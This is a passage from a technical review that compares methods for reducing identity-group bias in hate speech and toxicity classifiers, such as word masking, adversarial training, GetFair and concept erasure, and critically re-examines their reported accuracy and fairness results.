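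The improvement also didn't carry over to other datasets. On nine other datasets of hateful or offensive text, the baseline's average F1 was 0.61. The detectors with adversaries scored 0.60 or 0.61, and the masked detector scored 0.56. The researchers suggest that these datasets differ from Civil Comments in much more than their targets.

They also computed F1 for comments about each identity. The adversaries had little effect on F1 for the most common identities. For the rarer ones, F1 improved in about two thirds of the comparisons, but some of these groups have fewer than 300 test comments and the results are erratic. On comments about transgender people, for example, the baseline scored 0.63, the detector that hides only identity scored 0.56, and the one that hides class and identity but reveals occurrence scored 0.67.

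The paper gives no false positive or false negative rates by group, which leaves the main fairness question unanswered. A detector's F1 for comments about Muslims can stay the same even if it wrongly flags fewer of them and misses more attacks. Chen and colleagues more systematically test groups that are absent from the training data.

### Why masking costs different amounts

Schäfer and colleagues adapted their masking method from Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, where it cost far less. The difference starts with the choice of words. Ramponi and Tonelli looked for words associated with hate on Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They scored each word t with its pointwise mutual information with the hateful class c:

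PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) ÷ (p(t) p(c))]

The score is positive when a word appears in hateful posts more often than it would by chance. The researchers combined the scores across the platforms so that a word specific to one site ranked lower. Two annotators then sorted the top 200 words by hand.

The annotators separated authentic signs of hate from spurious ones. Words like "kill" and "idiots" count as authentic, and so do slurs, even though they name a group. Neutral names for groups, such as "muslim", "gay" and "women", are spurious because the detector shouldn't treat them as evidence of hate. Words unrelated to identity, such as "people" and "streets", are also spurious. The list of spurious identity words has only 40 entries, some of them odd ("guy", "america").

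Schäfer and colleagues skipped the manual check, which is why their mask also covers ordinary words like "world". Their rule makes no exception for slurs, so it would mask any slur common enough in comments about the group it insults.

The experiments also differ in which text the researchers alter. Ramponi and Tonelli replaced the 40 words with a special token in the training and development posts but left the test posts intact. During training, the detector can learn to associate the token with hate, but the token never appears in a test post. When a test post contains "muslims", the detector still uses the meaning that BERT learned from ordinary text, without the extra association with hate that the training posts could have added. Deleting the words works less well, perhaps because the detector then associates the words around the gap with hate instead.

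The table gives averages over the four platforms and three training runs. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain one of the 40 words.

| | Macro-F1, same platform | False positive rate, same platform | Macro-F1, other platforms | False positive rate, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.6 | 17.4 | 64.0 | 23.6 |
| Deletes identity words | 72.0 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
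| Masks identity words | 72.3 | 9.1 | 62.0 | 11.8 |

On average, masking roughly halved false positives and lowered macro-F1 by one to two points, but results varied. On Reddit, masking raised macro-F1 from 75.8 to 76.4. When a detector trained on Reddit was tested on Stormfront, masking lowered its macro-F1 from 69.6 to 63.5 and its false positive rate from 16.4% to 6.6%. The paper doesn't report how many hateful posts the detectors missed, but they probably missed more after masking, since their macro-F1 fell even though they wrongly flagged far fewer harmless posts with identity words.

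*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* deleted 25 identity words from both the training and test posts. On Gab, BERT's F1 for the hateful class fell from 67.9 to 63.4 and its recall from 66.8% to 60.1%, averaged over ten runs. But its accuracy on *New York Times* articles containing the same words, almost none of them hateful, rose from 77.8% to 89.8%. One article that the ordinary detector flagged discusses Africans for whom "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

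On Stormfront, where the same paper deleted only ten words, F1 fell by less than a point. But deletion also barely improved accuracy on the news articles, 92.3% of which the ordinary detector already classified correctly.

Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, found no loss of F1. They took a BERT detector of toxic Wikipedia comments and used a program that traces decisions back to individual words to find the 400 words that contributed most to toxic predictions. GPT-3.5-Turbo identified 93 of these as referring to characteristics protected by British equality law, such as race, religion, sex or disability. Two human experts identified fewer, 72 and 66, and a list of 51 identity terms from earlier research would have caught only nine.

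The researchers then edited the training comments in five ways, retrained the detector each time and tested it on unedited comments. The last column shows how many of each retrained detector's 400 most influential words refer to a protected characteristic.

| Change to the training comments | Macro-F1 | AUC | Protected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.986 | 93 |
| Delete comments that contain the words | 0.816 | 0.981 | 37 |
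| Delete the words | 0.828 | 0.981 | 40 |
| Replace each with a similar word | 0.812 | 0.983 | 56 |
| Add copies with five similar words | 0.783 | 0.981 | 80 |
| Replace each with a broader term | 0.812 | 0.983 | 51 |

Deleting the words raised macro-F1 by 1.3 points because the detector wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments. The score for "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged" fell from 0.88 to 0.16 in one retrained detector. AUC fell slightly, but it isn't strictly comparable with F1 because here it covers six kinds of toxicity and F1 covers only one. Still, a general lowering of scores could produce the same pattern, in which case raising the original detector's threshold might have achieved some of the gain.

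Replacing words did worse than deleting them. The researchers suggest that the replacements bring in new protected words, since the nearest neighbour of one group's name is often the name of another. Adding copies with replaced words makes this worse. If one toxic comment about a group produces five more about related groups, the training data links those groups' names more strongly with toxicity.

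The table below puts the four studies side by side, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Words hidden | Text altered | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues, Civil Comments | 751 | Training, test unclear | F1, toxic class | 64 | 55 |
| *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers*, Gab | 25 | Training and test | F1, hateful class | 67.9 | 63.4 |
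| Ramponi and Tonelli, four platforms | 40 | Training only | Macro-F1 | 73.6 | 72.3 |
| Greco and colleagues, Wikipedia | 93 | Training only | Macro-F1 | 81.5 | 82.8 |

The studies that left the test posts intact report the smallest losses in performance, which makes sense because the detector can still use a group's name to interpret the rest of the post. But some of the difference comes from the performance measure. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the hateful and harmless classes, and the harmless score usually changes little, so a loss of 1.3 points may correspond to a loss of about 2.5 points for the hateful class. The kind of label probably matters too, because an insult or a swear word is often enough for a Wikipedia comment to be labelled toxic, whereas hate speech must target a group.

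No study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. But Schäfer and colleagues' masked detector is clearly a weak baseline for judging their adversaries. A short, hand-checked list applied only to the training comments would have been a fairer comparison, and might have closed most of the gap between 0.55 and 0.64.

### Penalising a word instead of deleting it

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* also tried leaving the words in the text and training the detector not to react to them on their own. The researchers define a word's importance φ(w) as the average drop in the hate score when they hide the word, while a language model varies the words around it. Training then minimises

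L + α Σ φ(w)²

where L is the ordinary loss and the sum runs over the identity words in the post. The penalty discourages the detector from raising the score of every post that contains "Muslims". It doesn't stop the detector from reacting to "Muslims" in combination with a particular insult.

With α at 1, the detector classified 90.1% of the news articles correctly, about the same as after deletion, but its F1 on Gab was higher, at 66.7 instead of 63.4. With α at 0.1, its F1 on Gab was 69.5, slightly above the baseline's 67.9, and its accuracy on the news articles was 83.2%. As the names of groups became less important to the detector's decisions, words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important.

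Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, replaced the fixed word list with one that their program, the misuse detector, compiles during training. For each word, the program calculates the share of all posts containing it that the hate speech detector wrongly flags. If that share stays high, and the word also has a high importance φ(w), the word goes on the list. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers add the penalty

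λ Σ |ŷ − y| φ(w)²

where ŷ is the predicted score and y is the correct label, and they apply it only to misclassified posts. After another 1,000 steps they drop the penalty and let the detector train freely for 1,000 more.

The resulting list shares 12 words with the fixed list of 25. It adds some neutral words that the people who wrote the fixed list had overlooked, such as "immigrant" and "african", but also "nazi" and "terrorist". It leaves out "transgender" and "homosexual". The detector relied on these two words too, but mostly in posts that were hateful, so the program found few mistakes to learn from.

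| Detector on Gab, average of ten runs | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.0 | 48.6 | 41.5 | 59.2 |
| Penalty on the fixed list | 86.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 55.8 |
| Misuse detector | 89.1 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 52.5 |

The misuse detector lost almost nothing in accuracy or F1, but its recall fell by 6.6 percentage points, so it missed about 18 more of the 264 hateful test posts. Higher precision offset the lower recall in the F1 score. A platform that mainly wants to protect people from abuse would not consider the two detectors equally good.

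The result for the fixed list contradicts the earlier paper. With the same words, corpus and penalty strength, F1 rose by 1.6 points in the first study and fell by 3.7 in the second. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs in the first study, so it may be chance. The loss is harder to explain by chance, and Cai and colleagues attribute it to applying the penalty throughout training. Scores are lower overall in the second study, probably because only 10% of its test posts are hateful, against 23% in the first.

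F1 in their experiment varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.8 points. Results on Civil Comments should be steadier because the dataset is much larger, but the variation between seeds is another reason to distrust differences of one or two points in Schäfer and colleagues' single runs.

Cai and colleagues also noticed that penalising some words reduces the importance of others with similar meanings. In a test with a shorter list, "islamic" became less important along with "muslims" and "islam", though "islamic" wasn't on the list. An adversary may have similar side effects, which would explain how hiding other identities could have helped Schäfer and colleagues' detector with religious comments.

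### What an adversary can leave in place

Masking a group's name removes all the information the word carries before the encoder processes the post. If the test post is masked too, the detector may be unable to determine whether it attacks people at all. The adversary acts on the vector that the encoder produces from the whole sentence, so the encoder can still use the name to detect an attack on people, then represent the attack in the vector without identifying the group.

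Schäfer and colleagues found that a crude mask can lower F1 sharply, from 0.59 to 0.39 on comments about Muslims and from 0.53 to 0.30 on comments about Asian people. With the adversaries, F1 on comments about Muslims stayed between 0.58 and 0.60. Masking hardly changed F1 on comments about transgender people (0.63 to 0.62), so the loss depends heavily on the group and probably on which words the automatic rule picked.

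Some researchers divide the vector instead of removing anything from it. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) separates the part that represents the target from the part that represents what hate speech on different platforms has in common. *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024) has a similar design but uses a classifier's estimates of the target as labels. It justifies the separation by arguing that people often use the same abusive language against different groups. Yoder and colleagues, however, found that hate speech relies on stereotypes about particular groups. Without information about the target, a detector should still recognize abuse that could be aimed at any group, but it may miss abuse that depends on a stereotype.

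Masking also doesn't change posts that attack a group without naming it. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* quotes a Gab post saying that Donald Trump called Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes" and that this was simply the truth. Deleting "black" or "immigrant" would not change the post. Masking can miss variant spellings too. Ramponi and Tonelli's list contains "muslims" but not "Moslems", which appears in one of Schäfer and colleagues' toxic examples.

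An adversary can respond to indirect clues such as a country, a garment or a stereotype, as long as annotators have labelled the post with the right group. But if annotators didn't connect an attack with any identity, it counts as a post without a target, and an adversary trained on that label learns nothing about the group. The 39% of toxic comments without an identity label include such attacks as well as insults to individuals. Schäfer and colleagues hoped that a detector less dependent on names would recognise more of these comments, but they don't report separate results for them.

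Masking needs a list of words, which anyone can inspect, instead of a group label for every training post. It can also be used with a language model that a platform can prompt but not retrain. The verdicts of such models still depend on which group is named. Wang and Song tested four models on hateful sentences that were identical except for the group. Changing the group's name changed the verdict in 10.5% of templates for the most sensitive model and in 0.9% for the least sensitive. Giving the models a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap for women, and one model then missed more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

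Wang and Song didn't test replacing every group's name with the phrase "a protected group" before prompting the model. This would remove these differences, because the model would receive the same text each time. It would also preserve the information that a target is present, which an ordinary mask deletes. But the model might then make the same mistake about every group that it had made about only one, and the replacement wouldn't help with attacks that name no group.

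## Comparisons of methods on groups absent from training

New groups become targets of hate speech faster than researchers can label posts about them. In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) give the example of virologists during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adversarial training that only removes information about Muslims and women may not help with posts about virologists. Schäfer and colleagues tested this in one experiment that left religious groups out of training, but they didn't report error rates by group. Chen and colleagues designed a method called GetFair for this problem and compared it with five others.

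### How GetFair makes a filter

GetFair adds a filter after the encoder. In the experiments the filter is a single layer, which turns the post's vector s, a list of 256 numbers, into s̃:

s̃ = W s + b

Chen and colleagues doubt that one filter could remove the information about every group, so GetFair gives each group its own W and b. Training these separately would require posts about every group, and a new group has none. A second network, called a hypernetwork, instead generates W and b from the group's name. Its input is the name's GloVe embedding, a list of 300 numbers that reflects which words appear near the name in ordinary text. If the name has several words, GetFair averages their embeddings.

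To score "Muslims are being attacked daily", GetFair looks up the embedding of "muslim", generates the filter, applies it to the post's vector and passes the result to the classifier. It needs no training posts about Muslims, but it needs the post's target group as input. In the experiments, annotators' labels supply the target group, even for the test posts. A platform would have to detect the target automatically, and each mistake would produce the wrong filter.

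For a post about Muslim women, GetFair averages the parameters of the filters for Muslims and for women, then applies the averaged filter once. Chen and colleagues chose this over applying each filter separately and merging the outputs, because the vector filtered for women could still reveal that the post is about Muslims, and vice versa.

A full filter contains 65,792 numbers. To save memory, the hypernetwork builds each filter from much smaller matrices, whose size (the rank) is 1 on one dataset and 5 on the other. With a rank of 1, the output for a post about one group is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector. The classifier can still work because one number is enough to represent a hate score. But the fixed vector comes from the group's filter, so it could reveal the group.

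### What the training rewards

The encoder, the hypernetwork and the classifier train together to minimise

L_hate + μ L_align + γ L_imitate − λ L_target

L_hate is the ordinary loss on the hate labels. L_target is the loss of GetFair's adversary, the target discriminator, which estimates for each training group the probability that the filtered vector comes from a post about that group. Every post in the experiments has at least one target, so the discriminator does not learn to recognize posts that discuss no group.

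The discriminator has no output for a group absent from training, so it can't test whether that group's filter works. The alignment term is meant to make up for this. For every pair of training groups t and t′, it compares the similarity of their embeddings with the similarity of their filters, Θ_t and Θ_t′:

L_align = Σ (cos(t, t′) − cos(Θ_t, Θ_t′))²

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If "Christian" and "Jewish" have similar embeddings, they should get similar filters, and the filter for "Muslim" should then resemble both. But the hypernetwork has only seven names to learn this from on one dataset and five on the other. GloVe also has one embedding per spelling, so the embeddings of "black" and "white" reflect the colours as well as the groups.

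The imitation term is meant to protect accuracy by penalising the classifier for scoring the filtered vector differently from the unfiltered one. Its weight γ is 3, compared with 0.9 for λ.

Training alternates between one update of the discriminator and five updates of everything else, which leaves the discriminator little time to adapt. Chen and colleagues didn't train a probe, so we don't know how much group information GetFair removes.

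### The four tests

The experiments use two splits of Jigsaw (the identity-labelled part of Civil Comments) and two of Measuring Hate Speech. Each split holds out two groups from training. In Measuring Hate Speech, the held-out groups are whole categories, such as religion.

| Test | Held-out groups | Training posts | Hateful share in training | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 1 | Muslim, white | 110,221 | 10.7% | 12,004 |
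| Jigsaw 2 | Female, Black | 88,578 | 13.2% | 11,181 |
| Measuring Hate Speech 1 | Religion, sexuality | 18,703 | 22.0% | 2,985 |
| Measuring Hate Speech 2 | Age, disability | 31,392 | 21.6% | 559 |

The training posts mention none of the held-out groups, while every test post mentions at least one and may also mention groups that appear in training. BERT and GloVe have already learned from ordinary text about all of these groups, so the groups are absent only from the hate speech training data. A group name coined after GloVe's release in 2014 would be a harder test.

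The five comparison methods use the same BERT encoder. SAM is the masking method of Ramponi and Tonelli. FairReprogram, from *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022), leaves a trained detector unchanged and adds the same trigger to every input to make the decisions fairer. Bansal and Sharma argue in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) that removing a feature completely can reduce accuracy when the feature really affects the label, so their method, FEAG, estimates the size of the effect and trains the classifier to match it. LWBC gives more weight to training posts that contradict the usual associations in the data. THSD discourages the classifier from relying on words tied to particular groups.

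### Accuracy and thresholds

GetFair had the highest accuracy in all four tests. The table shows the first Jigsaw test. The shares of posts flagged follow from the reported accuracy and F1.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | 0.737 | 0.726 | 0.814 | 70% | 23% |
| FairReprogram | 0.689 | 0.596 | 0.804 | 46% | 9% |
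| SAM | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.597 | 79% | 51% |
| FEAG | 0.624 | 0.416 | 0.636 | 27% | 3% |
| THSD | 0.595 | 0.358 | 0.593 | 23% | 4% |
| LWBC | 0.507 | 0.645 | 0.509 | 90% | 88% |

LWBC's F1 is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged every post would score 0.66 on this test. LWBC flags too many posts, whereas FEAG and THSD miss about three quarters of the hateful ones.

Much of GetFair's lead may come from the threshold used to flag posts as hateful. About half of the test posts are hateful, but only 10.7% of the training posts are, so an ordinary threshold will tend to flag too few. FairReprogram's AUC is only 0.01 below GetFair's, so it ranks the posts almost as well. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.804 allows an accuracy and F1 of about 0.73. A better threshold could therefore bring FairReprogram almost level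 with GetFair.

The ranking also depends on the test set being balanced. In Civil Comments as a whole, roughly a quarter of the comments that mention Muslims or white people are toxic. If the test set had that share and each method flagged toxic and non-toxic comments at the same rates as before, GetFair's accuracy would be 75%, no better than flagging nothing. FairReprogram and FEAG would reach 80% and THSD 78%. GetFair would still have the best F1, at 0.59, ahead of FairReprogram's 0.54.

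Some of the AUC figures are doubtful. THSD's AUC is within 0.002 of its accuracy in every test, while GetFair's is 0.07 to 0.11 higher than its accuracy. THSD's AUC was probably computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which makes it almost the same as accuracy when half the posts are hateful. This would understate how well the method ranks posts. FEAG's reported AUC of 0.42 in the second test on Measuring Hate Speech can't be right. FEAG flagged 54% of hateful posts and passed 80% of harmless ones, and every flagged post has a higher score than every passed one, so its AUC must be at least 0.54 × 0.80, or about 0.43.

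The competing methods also did much worse than their own papers suggest. Bansal and Sharma found that FEAG was more accurate overall than standard training on toxicity data. SAM reduced false positives when Ramponi and Tonelli tested it, but here it flagged half of the harmless posts. In the second Jigsaw test, LWBC flagged 62% of hateful posts and 75% of harmless ones, so reversing its decisions would have made it more accurate. The unfamiliar groups may explain part of these poor results, but a result worse than guessing on 11,181 posts suggests that training failed or the implementation has an error.

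### Fairness scores

The clearest evidence for GetFair comes from the first test on Measuring Hate Speech. GetFair and SAM had almost the same accuracy (0.711 and 0.705) and F1 (0.659 and 0.658), but GetFair missed hateful posts much more evenly across groups. Its nFNED, the average distance between a group's false negative rate and the overall rate, was 0.004, compared with 0.233 for SAM. The test set has 1,496 hateful posts, far too many for that difference to be due to chance.

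HF, the harmonic mean of nFPED and nFNED, is less reliable. LWBC had the best HF in the same test, 0.0046 against GetFair's 0.0055, because it flagged nearly every post. In the second Jigsaw test, THSD's HF of 0.0026 was close to GetFair's best score of 0.0023, even though THSD had an nFNED of 0.084. If the two held-out groups, women and Black people, had equal numbers of hateful posts and none in common, that nFNED would mean that THSD's false negative rates for them differed by 17 percentage points.

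GetFair's HF overstates its fairness in this test too. An HF of 0.0023 would mean near-perfect fairness, but GetFair's nFNED of 0.057 would correspond to a difference of 11 points, on top of an overall false negative rate of about 25%. That nFNED is still the smallest of the six methods.

The second test on Measuring Hate Speech is too small to rank the best methods. It has 559 posts, and GetFair classified only about one more of them correctly than FairReprogram did. GetFair's nFPED was 0.0019 and FairReprogram's was 0.0245. If each held-out group accounted for half of the 282 harmless posts, and the true false positive rate for both groups was 39% (about GetFair's overall rate), chance alone would typically produce an nFPED of about 0.02. The two results are therefore compatible with equal fairness. The reported accuracies also seem to come from single runs, because five of the six correspond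 to a whole number of correct decisions out of 559, which would be unlikely for averages over several runs.

A large gap in false positives between groups can come from differences in the posts other than the group's name. When Wang and Song tested the language model GLM, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people, eight contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Chen and colleagues used real posts that were not matched across groups, so their nFPED reflects both the detector's response to a group and differences in what people write about each group.

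### What the ablations suggest about the cost

The comparison does not include an ordinary BERT detector trained on the same posts, so the paper has only indirect evidence of how much using GetFair reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues changed one part of GetFair at a time and repeated the first test on each dataset.

| Version | Jigsaw F1 | Jigsaw HF | Measuring Hate Speech F1 | Measuring Hate Speech HF |
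|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GetFair, BERT | 0.726 | 0.0042 | 0.659 | 0.0055 |
| No imitation term | 0.719 | 0.0193 | 0.644 | 0.0051 |
| No alignment term | 0.718 | 0.0432 | 0.671 | 0.0152 |
| Filters separately, then merges | 0.385 | 0.0284 | 0.487 | 0.0077 |
| DistilGPT2 instead of BERT | 0.699 | 0.0051 | 0.688 | 0.0055 |
| RoBERTa instead of BERT | 0.750 | 0.0071 | 0.786 | 0.0034 |

All of these versions keep the discriminator on, so none can replace the missing baseline. Dropping the alignment term raised F1 on Measuring Hate Speech by 0.011 and nearly tripled HF. Chen and colleagues suspect that weaker filtering left the classifier more information about the target to use. If they are right, better filtering of unfamiliar groups lowered F1 by about one point. But on Jigsaw, dropping the same term lowered F1 by 0.009, and both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

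Without the imitation term, F1 fell by 0.007 on Jigsaw and 0.015 on Measuring Hate Speech. The filter may have discarded something useful that the imitation term partly recovered. The term might also just make training more stable.

Merging separately filtered vectors reduced F1 drastically, which the paper presents as evidence for averaging the filters' parameters instead. But if the single layer is linear, the two procedures give exactly the same result:

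½ (W₁s + b₁) + ½ (W₂s + b₂) = ½ (W₁ + W₂) s + ½ (b₁ + b₂)

The loss must therefore have another cause. The layer may be non-linear because it includes an activation function, or the code may add the vectors instead of averaging them. The paper uses the term "sum pooling" for this step, but its formula is an average. Training may also have failed.

The choice of encoder made more difference than the alignment or imitation terms. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised F1 on Measuring Hate Speech by 0.127, so a detector with GetFair's filter can reach 0.786 on unfamiliar groups. An ordinary RoBERTa without the filter might do better. Part of the gain may come from the threshold. With BERT, GetFair missed 44% of the hateful posts in this test, although its AUC was 0.826. By the same bell-curve calculation, a better threshold could have raised its F1 to about 0.75.

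### Tests that include an untreated detector

No later study appears to have rerun GetFair or added the missing baseline. Jin and colleagues cite GetFair as work on fairer classifiers but don't include it in their main tests. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT with six other debiasing methods on Jigsaw data. On posts about religious groups, the ordinary detector's accuracy was 85.9%, and the debiased versions ranged from 84.8% to 86.8%. Because these groups appeared in the training data and GetFair wasn't tested, the result can't be used to estimate how much accuracy GetFair loses. But it shows that a debiased BERT needn't perform as badly as LWBC or THSD did in GetFair's benchmark.

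Two years before GetFair, Ludwig and colleagues compared detectors trained with an adversary to untreated detectors on groups absent from training. They used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts labelled normal, offensive or hateful, and kept only posts about exactly one of three targets: race, religion or sexual orientation. Each detector was trained on labelled posts about one target, and the adversary was trained to distinguish these from unlabelled posts about a second. The third target was absent from training. The encoder was an LSTM, which is weaker than BERT.

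The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the possible choices of targets. In curriculum labelling, the detector labels the unlabelled posts, then retrains on those it is most confident about. This method does not remove group information.

| Training method | Target with labelled posts | Target with unlabelled posts | Absent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary, with extra paraphrases and balanced classes | 0.513 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
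| Adversary | 0.517 | 0.496 | 0.487 |
| Curriculum labelling | 0.525 | 0.498 | 0.488 |

The second row is the right baseline for the adversary because both use the same expanded and balanced data. Compared with that baseline, the adversary did not lower macro-F1 on the familiar target, and raised it by 0.021 on the second target and 0.012 on the absent one. Curriculum labelling did slightly better, so these gains don't require hiding the target. The unlabelled posts alone don't explain the gains either, since MixUp also used those posts but scored only 0.476 on the second target.

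The adversary did not consistently improve performance on absent targets. When the labelled posts were about sexual orientation and the unlabelled ones about religion, macro-F1 on posts about race fell from 0.42 to 0.39. The improvement came mostly from the offensive class, where average F1 rose from 0.288 to 0.312, compared with a rise from 0.683 to 0.689 for hate speech. Ludwig and colleagues don't report false positive or false negative rates by group, so their test measures detection of hate against new groups better than fairness between groups.

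Jin and colleagues tested a much simpler correction that could also work for a new group. They put the names of seven groups into 333 sentence templates and measured how much a detector's average score for each group differed from the usual score for the same sentences. They subtracted this difference, the bias, from the detector's score for every post about the group. For example, a score of 0.65 with a bias of 0.13 becomes 0.52. Like GetFair, the correction requires the group's name and each post's target but no training posts about the group.

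On posts generated by GPT-3.5, the correction raised the share of hateful posts that Google's Perspective caught from 62% to 78% for posts about women and from 55% to 75% for those about disabled people. For Black people, Perspective's recall fell from 97% to 84% and its precision rose from 84% to 89%. Its average F1 over the seven groups rose from 0.84 to 0.88. The generated posts follow the same list of test cases as the templates, so the gain may be smaller on real posts. The correction hardly changed the results of Llama Guard 3, a language model trained for moderation, because nearly all of its scores were close to 0 or 1. The larger version had an average F1 of 0.95 before the correction, but it caught only 79% of hateful posts about immigrants, and 80% after the correction.

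## How the cost grows as more group information is removed

Most experiments so far report each method at a single strength, so they can't show whether removing the first half of the group information lowers accuracy less than removing the second half. Xia and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy sharply only after several epochs of adversarial training, which suggests that it does, but unstable training could have caused the same drop. Freezing the encoder and removing information from its vectors in small steps would be a cleaner test.

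### Erasing a direction

The simplest erasers are linear. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method whose detector was about ten points less accurate on FDCL18, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the group. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and its list of weights, θ, is a direction in the vector space. INLP then deletes each vector's component along that direction:

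x ← x − θ (θ·x) ÷ (θ·θ)

The classifier now gives every post the same score. A newly trained classifier may still predict the group using another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until no linear classifier does much better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension, so the number of rounds determines how much group information is removed.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, showed that INLP can delete more dimensions than it needs to. The direction that best predicts the group depends on correlations among the numbers in the vector, and it usually differs from the direction along which the groups differ on average. Their alternative, R-LACE, fixes the number of deleted dimensions in advance and solves

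min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(group, θ·Px)

Here P is a projection that deletes the chosen number of dimensions. Training adjusts the classifier θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. This is adversarial training in which only a single projection can change the vectors. The problem has no exact solution for classifiers, so R-LACE alternates small steps on θ and P.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found an exact formula for removing group information that a linear classifier could use. They proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about the group if and only if every group has the same mean vector. Equal means are enough because the usual training losses are convex, so replacing every vector with its group's mean can't raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are all equal, this replacement gives every post the same vector, and the classifier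 does no better than one that ignores the post.

An eraser therefore only has to move the means together, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. For two groups, let m be the overall mean, δ the difference between the groups' means and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. The formula then reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)) ÷ (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

The fraction measures how far a vector leans towards one group, and the vector moves back along δ by that amount. One step is enough. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the parts of speech better than the best constant guess. Removing more dimensions than necessary may partly explain INLP's poor accuracy on FDCL18.

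### What linear erasure leaves behind

Groups with equal means can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the vector is −1 or +1, equally often, for tweets in one dialect, and always 0 for tweets in the other. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the number, but its square is always 1 for the first dialect and 0 for the second. A neural network with one hidden layer can learn an equivalent function, so a detector with several layers after the erasure can still use the dialect.

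Even a detector with a single linear layer may flag the groups at different rates. For example, its score could be 9 for a tenth of the posts about group A and −1 for the rest, while posts about group B score +1 or −1 equally often. The mean score is zero for both groups, but with a threshold of zero, the detector flags 10% of the posts about group A and 50% of those about group B.

Belrose and colleagues also tested fairness on a dataset of short biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession and the attribute to erase is gender. LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This undid about two thirds of the fairness gain, even though refitting did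 not change the vectors or the gender information in them. The refitted classifier could presumably use differences between men and women within a profession, which can remain even when the overall means for men and women are equal.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much of the erased information nonlinear probes recover. For each eraser, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines with curved boundaries, and reported the accuracy of the best probe. On two sets of tweets and the biographies, with BERT fine-tuned for the task, that probe still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier eraser was applied.

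Probes can also fail to find information that has not been erased. In one test, neural networks scored no better than chance while a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. The neural networks reached a similar accuracy after the researchers compressed the vectors, so the information had been there before compression. The probes in the dialect experiments were mostly neural networks of one design, and may have missed some leakage for the same reason.

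### A curve from tweet sentiment

Akbari and colleagues developed an eraser called Obliviator that also removes nonlinear information, a little in each round. It relies on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between two variables. Roughly, HSIC takes smooth functions of the vector and of the group label and adds up the squares of the covariances between them. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the vector and the group are statistically independent. In each round, Obliviator trains a small network to produce new vectors z that minimise

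HSIC(z, group) − τ₁ HSIC(z, original vector) − τ₂ HSIC(z, previous vector) − τ₃ HSIC(z, task label)

It then extracts the features of z that are most strongly related to the original vector, the previous vector and the task label, but have no covariance with the group. These features are the input to the next round. Without task labels, Obliviator drops the terms that use them.

Running the probes after each round of removal gives a curve of accuracy against remaining group information. The clearest such curve comes from predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, not from detecting hate speech. The attribute removed is the writer's race, inferred from dialect, and the vectors come from DeepMoji, an older encoder trained on emoji.

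Akbari and colleagues varied how closely race and sentiment were linked. In the balanced version, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones are in African American English. In the version with an 80% skew, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in the dialect. The table shows sentiment accuracy in percent.

| Best probe's accuracy on race | Balanced | 60% skew | 70% skew | 80% skew |
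|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

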